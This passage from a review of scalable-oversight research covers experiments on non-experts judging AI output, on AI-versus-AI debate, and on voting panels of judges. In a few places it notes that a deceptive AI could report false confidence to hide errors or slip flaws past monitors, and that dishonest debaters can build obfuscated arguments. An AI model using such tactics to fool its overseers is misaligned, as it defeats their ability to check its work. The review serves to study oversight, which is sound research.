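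A lack of subject knowledge could produce the same pattern. Someone who can't tell whether an exception to a legal rule applies may read a page that refutes the AI and not notice. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, which need different remedies. People can probably learn to look for contrary evidence much faster than they can learn a field like surgery. Financial incentives did not solve the problem, since confidence in wrong answers still rose among the participants who earned bonuses for being right.

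Recchia and colleagues write that their negative findings apply to the simple methods and settings they tried, and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They add that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts. But they point out that an overseer may lean towards the AI before seeing any answer. Someone judging whether a capable model is telling the truth about being aligned already knows what it is likely to claim, and may work for an organisation that hopes the claim is true.

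### Medical decisions with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK that closely resembled Ajeya Cotra's medical example of sandwiching. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

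Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this last group used a search engine or went straight to a health website they trusted.

Given the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. Using a chatbot did not bring people closer to the doctors' performance. People without one chose the right response about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

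The chatbots' knowledge often failed to reach people's final answers, for two reasons. First, people often left out symptoms, and a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, when one did come up, many people failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. Even an overseer with a complete report to read would still face the problem of picking out the correct suggestions.

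*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) contains a small parallel. Five doctors rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions and saw clear differences between the chatbots, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally. However, the two groups rated partly different qualities. For instance, the doctors rated medical accuracy, while the laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand, and the chatbots may have been equally clear.

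Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants, and their results on a scenario poorly predicted how people would do on it. An experiment that uses AI systems in place of non-experts could therefore make assisted oversight look better than it is. The study used chatbots from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but they think it is unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

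### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together tend to outperform either alone when people are better than the AI, but tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. This suggests giving people only the cases where they have an advantage. Jain and colleagues did this by using an AI fact-checker's confidence to decide whether to accept its rating or a person's.

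The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth, so the scores measure how closely everyone else matched trained judges. The human participants were Prolific workers screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the majority of those attempts.

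The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Using the workers' vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's answers for the rest, raised accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

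They then tried nine ways of showing workers what the AI had found, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The figures below are for individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
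| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers agree with it more often, whether or not it was right. They gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about as much when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this, and showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also made workers significantly worse at catching errors. Workers placed their trust better when they saw quotations without a verdict, gaining eight points when the AI was right and 2.5 points when it was wrong. The 2.5-point gain could easily be chance, so the quotations avoided the harm caused by a verdict but did not clearly help workers catch more mistakes.

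In a larger round, the majority vote of workers given quotations was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined result to 91.3%. Some of these workers had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a later round, workers from the same pool, now more experienced, scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Unless the weaker workers had dropped out, practice improved accuracy at least as much as the best form of AI help.

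Dividing the work by the AI's confidence also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences it rated without human review. Even in the best combination, those made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. The method relies on an AI being unsure when it is wrong. That may not hold for a new kind of research problem, and a deceptive AI could report high confidence to hide a mistake.

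### Catching more errors or agreeing more often

One of Jain's nine presentations resembled the paired arguments in Recchia's first experiment. Workers saw two full write-ups by the AI, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They scored 64.9%, slightly below workers with no help, and were no better at catching errors. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the write-ups because they were so long. Recchia's participants could also question the model after reading its arguments, which may have made the arguments more useful. Or the benefit in Recchia's experiment may not be real, since it came from an unplanned analysis of one question per person.

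That uncertain result is the best evidence in these studies that any form of help made non-experts catch more errors. Research suggestions did not change how many errors people caught, and made them trust right answers less. Quotations mainly made people more willing to accept right answers, which keeps them from rejecting good work but not from accepting bad work. Verdicts with explanations or confidence scores made people agree with the AI more but catch fewer errors. For an organisation that relies on non-expert reviewers, the safest of these options is to show them the AI's sources but not its conclusion. Even with that help, workers missed 36% of the AI's errors on the sentences it was least sure about.

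## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Recchia and colleagues showed people an AI's arguments for both answers to a question, but neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. Debate adds rebuttals, and because each debater wins by persuading the judge, each has a reason to find and point out weaknesses in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

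*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, based on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. If the claim holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and a judge can get honest answers from systems that know much more than the judge does.

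One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Bob can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her wrong total, at least one of them must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions they are arguing over a single number, so the judge can catch the error by checking Alice's addition and testing whether that number is prime.

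Computer scientists can state this advantage precisely. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle the class of problems called NP by checking one submitted answer. The same judge can settle a class called PSPACE by refereeing a debate between perfect players. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, and it includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy. It assumes debaters who never miss a flaw and a judge who never gets the final check wrong, and they wrote that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough.

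In 2018, AI systems could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, and they were weaker than people on most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They tested this with images of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge. The program named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

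### A dispute about a spy story

In later experiments, the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. The stories came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman's participants had taken. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. Software marked the genuine quotations so the judge could tell them from invented ones.

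*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes a debate about "The Cool War", a story about a Russian spy called Pashkov. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued, correctly, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The other argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began by considering the two answers equally likely.

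The first debater quoted a report of the arrest of two Cuban agents, who said that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The second quoted what Pashkov said at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the second answer, but asked the first debater to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov. The first debater quoted a line in which Pashkov describes his size as "short and fat". Now at 60% for the scapegoat answer, the judge asked how the framing had worked. The first debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the sale. The opponent had not disputed any of this, and the judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer.

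A different judge considered the same question with only a consultant, who was arguing for the wrong answer. This judge asked for the evidence on the other side. The consultant mentioned the arrests but not the invoice in the car or the Cubans' claim that someone had framed them. After eleven replies, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because debate succeeded where consultancy failed, so they show how an opponent can help but not how often.

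### From written arguments to live debates

The first experiments with QuALITY, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. The researchers hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored at least 90% on a reading test. Unlike the judges in the later experiments, they could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw the story alone, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, which makes about 13,000 judgements if all 1,472 questions in the published data were used in all three conditions.

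Quotations improved the workers' scores, but adding arguments to them did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these questions, workers scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with quotations, and 72% with quotations and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

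*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, because the writers in the group's earlier experiment had not answered each other. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a group of 32 who had taken part in a trial. They could again see the story, and had five minutes for each judgement. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments as well, a difference too small to rule out chance. They declined to answer about 7% of the time in both cases. Neither experiment included consultancy.

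Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge question the debaters, and let the debate run until the judge chose to stop, so a debater could never count on the last word. They also used better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The same people served as debaters and judges. They learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss the debates that went wrong.

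Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. If debate had no advantage, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 25. No group judged without help, but most judges began close to even odds, so their unaided score would probably have been about 50%. Each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates, although somebody will usually have a perfect record when each judge handles so few. The judges were overconfident despite their practice. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

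Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. As a consultant, it left judges right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were much better at deceiving the judge, and succeeded in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer.

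Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results from AI debaters. They had a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that a second model expected to be most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21. To avoid using the answer key, they selected judges by how well the judges explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. Irving and Askell had asked for this kind of filter, though the experiment doesn't show whether it picked out more accurate judges. The judges spent more than a thousand hours on the task.

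| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50%, estimated | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50%, estimated | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan's human judges were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. Readers with unlimited time had scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, but Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that all of these readers had answered correctly, so the right score to compare the judges with is between 89% and 100%. Debate therefore closed between 70% and 97% of the gap between unaided judges and readers, a better result than any in the chatbot experiments.

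But a judge could have done slightly better by accepting the direct answer of an AI model that could read the whole story, which was right 92.5% of the time. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for situations in which nobody can trust the direct answer. But the human judges added nothing to the accuracy of an honest model, so they would be worth having only if the model might lie.

Consultancy alone raised people's accuracy from 60% to 78%, so almost two-thirds of the gain from debate came from hearing from somebody who had read the story, even though that person argued for the wrong answer half the time. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by another ten points, the same margin as among Michael's human debaters. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, so they had less need of a debater to tell them what was in it, which may explain why they gained nothing.

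### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weaker AI models served as judges, and the tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's lead over consultancy shrank on these tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Because Kenton's judges were all AI models, the results are only indirect evidence about non-experts.

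Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate does help when the judge can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark. A stronger AI model proposed a solution and defended it. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy condition had no critic. The consultant defended its own answer, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier experiments, which handicapped consultancy by assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

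They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Overseers need this improvement most, and the sources and suggestions in the fact-checking and web-search experiments did not produce it.

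In the successful pairs, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when working from the solution alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Among the correct verdicts Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the stronger models may have succeeded for other reasons.

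Even the successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so an organisation that simply accepted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Rebuttals added nothing, since the judges did equally well after one message from the critic. But these critics were free to give their honest opinion. A judge's checking would matter more if the critic wanted to mislead, and this experiment doesn't show how well it would work in that case.

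### Missing text and missing expertise

When a judge has not read a story, a quotation can supply the missing information and often settles the point, as in Bowman's experiment with QuALITY. The judge already has the skill to use the quotation, since anybody who reads English can see why an invoice planted in a stolen car suggests a frame-up. Michael's human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and that was usually enough.

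Non-experts overseeing alignment research, by contrast, may have the whole paper in front of them and still be unable to assess it. Suppose two AI systems debate the training method imagined earlier, which halved how often a model lied in honesty tests. One quotes that result from the paper. The other quotes the appendix, which shows that the test questions had the same unusual format as the training examples, and argues that the model may have learned to recognise the format. Both quotations are genuine, so checking them against the paper cannot settle what the experiment means. To decide that, the judge has to know how readily models pick up on such patterns and what a more honest model would have done on other tests.

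The selection of questions also makes the story experiments easier. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when one answer was plainly false, the writer defending it was at a strong disadvantage. On questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, the two sides were more evenly matched because both answers could be partly right. Michael and Khan both used only questions on which all the readers with unlimited time had agreed. They needed that agreement for a reliable answer key, but requiring it removed many of the questions that most resemble fuzzy research tasks, on which competent people disagree.

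Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only a limited kind of expertise gap. They doubted that debate would draw out knowledge that experts build up from many examples and cannot easily put into words. Much research judgement probably relies on this kind of knowledge. An experienced researcher may distrust a result because it resembles several earlier ones that failed to hold up, without being able to point to a line that is wrong.

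### Reducing a dispute to points a judge can check

Defenders of debate can reply that a judge never has to assess the whole paper, because the debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement to something simple, as in the prime number example. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular step is the first mistake, and the debate continues until she and Bob disagree about one inference. If she accepts that there is only one object of each of two kinds, but denies a conclusion that follows directly, a judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what the objects are. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could hide a flaw from both the judge and the opponent.

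Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, extend this approach to research that rests on many pieces of evidence. In their example, an AI agent called Alice has written a social-science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everybody agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the true share is no more than half, then at least one-sixth of all the papers are ones she has misrepresented. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from those she has counted as support, and his chance of finding a misrepresented one is at least

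(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time, however many papers there are. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. When a paper is too hard to judge, Alice has to break the claim about it into smaller claims in the same way, and so on until a person can judge the last claim directly. At each level Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim, so with three levels he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. The debaters may have to repeat the process a few hundred times to be confident of finding it.

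Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters under these rules. The proof relies on human judgement being right about the smallest claims, which is a difficulty for an AI-assisted non-expert. That is reasonable for claims like "this number is prime" or "this sentence appears in the log". But judging whether "this paper is sound" takes an expert, and breaking that claim down leads to others, such as whether a control group was adequate, that may need an expert too. Someone also has to approve the rule for combining the answers. In the example, a judge must know whether a majority of published papers is a good test of the assumption, and it might be a poor one in a young field with few papers.

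Narrowing the dispute may not expose one kind of dishonest argument. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which people debated physics questions with surprising answers. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many plausible steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake, so the honest debater had nothing specific to show the judge. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Li's rules avoid it for claims that can be divided into parts without becoming too sensitive to small errors. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in their own debates, but those debates were about stories, and a debater could usually answer a false claim by quoting the line that contradicted it.

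## Debates about unfamiliar science

Unlike judges of the story debates, lay judges of a scientific dispute usually have no quotation that settles the matter. They have to weigh the debaters' claims against what they already believe about the subject, which may be wrong. Carro and colleagues tested people in this position in an October 2026 paper accepted at NeurIPS.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. In each pair, one statement was true and the other was false but about as long and detailed. The false statement fitted a mistaken belief about the subject as a whole. For supersonic flight, the mistaken belief is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The true statement is that the United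 States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then gave up. Someone who holds the mistaken belief will find the false statement plausible and the true one odd.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate about supersonic flight, the honest side cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976 and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over US territory. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde would know which side is right, but one who doesn't would have to choose between two confident assertions without the marked quotations that judges of the story debates had.

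The judges were Prolific users whose first language was English. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 judgements. They mostly excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They asked participants not to look anything up. About half of the judges began with the false general belief, and where one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its members at random. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and in most conditions then chose between the same statements again.

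### What an opponent adds

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who did so before and after questioning a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The judges' starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had written the false statements to appeal to people with the false general belief. Those people chose the true statement only 20% of the time before the debate. The low starting score makes the gain look more impressive than it is. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin after the debate, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the actual improvement. The final score of 57.6% is also not clearly above chance with so few people. But the judges were not answering at random.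 Only four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with about 19 expected from coin-tossing.

An earlier experiment on prior beliefs found a smaller gain from a higher starting accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Its 68 judges, selected from 650 candidates on Prolific, were split evenly between mainstream and sceptical views on the pandemic. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

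Judges with mainstream views had little initial advantage over sceptics, since both groups began with accuracy between 59% and 65%. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing how a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one. Debate outperformed consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by about 5 among sceptics, though the second difference could be due to chance.

A change in accuracy reflects both how many wrong answers people corrected and how many right answers they gave up, and both papers give enough detail to separate the two. The shares below are calculated from the published figures, and for Rahman's study they cover the mainstream judges.

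| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from judges who started with the right answer and kept it when an opponent contradicted the misleading side. Without an opponent, these judges were easily misled. When Rahman's consultants argued for a false answer, judges who had started with the true one gave it up about half the time.

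That protection is useful, but an overseer also needs debate to correct their mistakes. In both studies, more than half of the judges who began with the wrong answer still held it after the debate. A reviewer inclined to believe a flawed safety result is in the same position as these judges.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the people who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carried over. The evidence is thin, because the true difference between the two groups could be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction, and neither score is clearly above chance.

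The study shows that debate improved non-experts' judgments, but it can't show that they matched experts, because no expert judged the same debates. If specialists would have chosen the true statement at least 90% of the time, debate closed at most about a third of the gap between them and the non-experts. Comparing the two groups would also require a better answer key. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but wrote both the true and false versions themselves, and no specialist checked them. For example, one "true" statement says that the US banned supersonic passenger flights, but a historian of aviation might object that the 1973 ban covered only flights over US territory. The questions were also hard only because the facts were obscure. None required a judge to follow a long chain of reasoning or decide what an experiment implied.

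### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. The figures here are for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
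| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to attribute to chance. The order of the arguments affected the answers of the three small models at the bottom. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. This refers to how the judges' accuracy changed between the start and end of the debate. The five larger models still all finished at least 20 points more accurate than the people. Someone who skipped the debate and accepted Claude Sonnet 4's first answer would have been right 85% of the time. The human judges fell far short of this deference baseline, even though it used a weaker model than the debaters.

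Neither comparison fairly tests human against machine judgement. The models had probably met the relevant facts in training, which left them little to learn from a debate, while the human sample was balanced so that about half started with a false belief. To make the conditions more alike, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then went from 13% to 8% after debate and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. People with the false belief had gone from 20% to 44%. But the models were role-playing, unlike a person who has never heard of Concorde. They were instructed to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the debate gave good enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have treated these demands as contradictory.

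Rahman and colleagues got a different result with a similar method. GPT-4o judged their COVID-19 debates with 69.8% accuracy, about as well as people did. When they gave it the beliefs and demographic details of their human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. Khan and colleagues found that people did better than AI judges in the hidden-text debates, where no judge could have known the answer beforehand. Prior knowledge would explain much of this pattern. Models have a large advantage on questions whose answers were in their training data, and that advantage may shrink or disappear on new research results.

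Even so, these figures raise a doubt about whether a human non-expert is the best substitute for a trained overseer. The alternative is a second AI model, which is cheaper, has more knowledge of most subjects and can read every transcript. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for flaws in code. It beat individual people, and teams of people working with it did no better than the model alone. A non-expert would have to contribute something that the second model lacks. That could be independence, because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI it is judging, or have an incentive to hide its faults. None of these experiments tested for that.

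A longer debate may also help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on feedback from an AI judge, then repeated the training with a judge that could not solve the problems itself. The weakened judge received the solution, a critic's reply and a rebuttal. Accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with only the solution and the reply. It is unknown whether a rebuttal would help a lay person as much.

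### Confident judges, votes and group discussion

Carro and colleagues tested two approaches an organisation could take if individual lay judges are unreliable: relying only on the judges who are sure, or combining the judgements of several.

After a debate, people's judgements were 61% accurate overall. Accuracy rose to 75% among judgements in which people were at least 85% confident, which still left one in four wrong. These confident judgements made up about 28% of the total. The other 72% must have been right only about 56% of the time, so somebody else would have to decide most of the cases.

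To study voting, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and combined their individual answers. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest score in the human experiments, but the weighted vote got only two more groups right than the simple majority vote did after the debate. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these groups were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added perhaps four to seven points.

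A gain of that size is about what probability theory predicts. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each judge is independently right with probability *p* = 0.59, a majority vote of three judges would be right 63% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges about 97% of the time. But when judges are more often wrong than right, larger panels do worse. At *p* = 0.44, the final accuracy of people with the false general belief, three judges would be right 41% of the time and 101 judges only about 11%.

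The results for Carro's groups depended on what the judges believed at the start. With confidence weighting, groups in which most members began with the true general belief rose from 72.2% to 86.1%. Groups in which most began with the false belief rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, a larger gain that still left them below chance. An organisation could not tell from the votes alone which kind of group it had.

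### Errors that voting cannot remove

Votes cancel errors only to the extent that judges make different ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct, sets out the effect in a formula. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, the random variation in the vote of *K* judges is proportional to

[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), the variance of a panel's average error shrinks steadily as the panel grows. With *ρ* = 0.5, it never falls below half that of a single judge, so a panel of any size reduces variance no more than two independent judges would. In one test, the best models shared most of their mistakes, and the most accurate of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

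People share mistakes too. In Jain's fact-checking study, each sentence received about 5.5 ratings from Prolific workers. The majority of five equally accurate, independent raters would be correct about 90% of the time, but the workers' majority was correct only 80.6% of the time because some sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

Weighting votes by confidence does not solve this problem. According to *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, it is the statistically optimal way to combine votes under quite general assumptions. But it works only if confidence indicates being right, and confidence may instead indicate that the evidence seems to point one way. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) examined diagnoses by 102 radiologists reading mammograms and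 13 physicians reading images of the lower spine. Later medical findings had established the right answers. The more the experts agreed about a case, the more confident each of them was, whether or not the majority was correct. On a case that misleads most judges, then, the wrong votes would tend to carry the most weight. The judges in that study were trained, so expertise makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them.

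Debate barely helped AI panels in which most members had been instructed to hold a false belief. When Carro and colleagues gave this instruction to two of the three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, the majority was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Panels of seven, with four such members, went from 17% to 21%. AI judges can also lean the same way without any instruction. In 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and procedure that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the AI judges' errors were approvals of wrong solutions. Adding more judges with that leaning would do little to stop bad work.

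Discussion could in principle improve on voting, because one member who knows the crucial fact can tell the others. In Carro's experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Other people instead exchanged arguments with two AI models, one defending each statement. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

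Panels of seven AI judges with a mixture of models and different assigned personalities improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by deliberating, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personalities, the experiment can't show which caused the improvement.

Recruiting a varied panel of lay people is hard because people who differ in age, politics and occupation may all lack the same piece of technical knowledge. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats systematic error in human judgements as an unsolved problem for AI training, and lists prior beliefs and limited attention among its causes. Suppose that seven reviewers without alignment training read a debate about the honesty tests described earlier, and none of them knows that models can learn to recognise a test. If the debate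 does not convince them of this, they will all vote the same way with high confidence. If one of the seven did know, the others would outvote that person six to one, unless the procedure gave the objection more weight than a single vote.

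## Judges facing arguments built to persuade them

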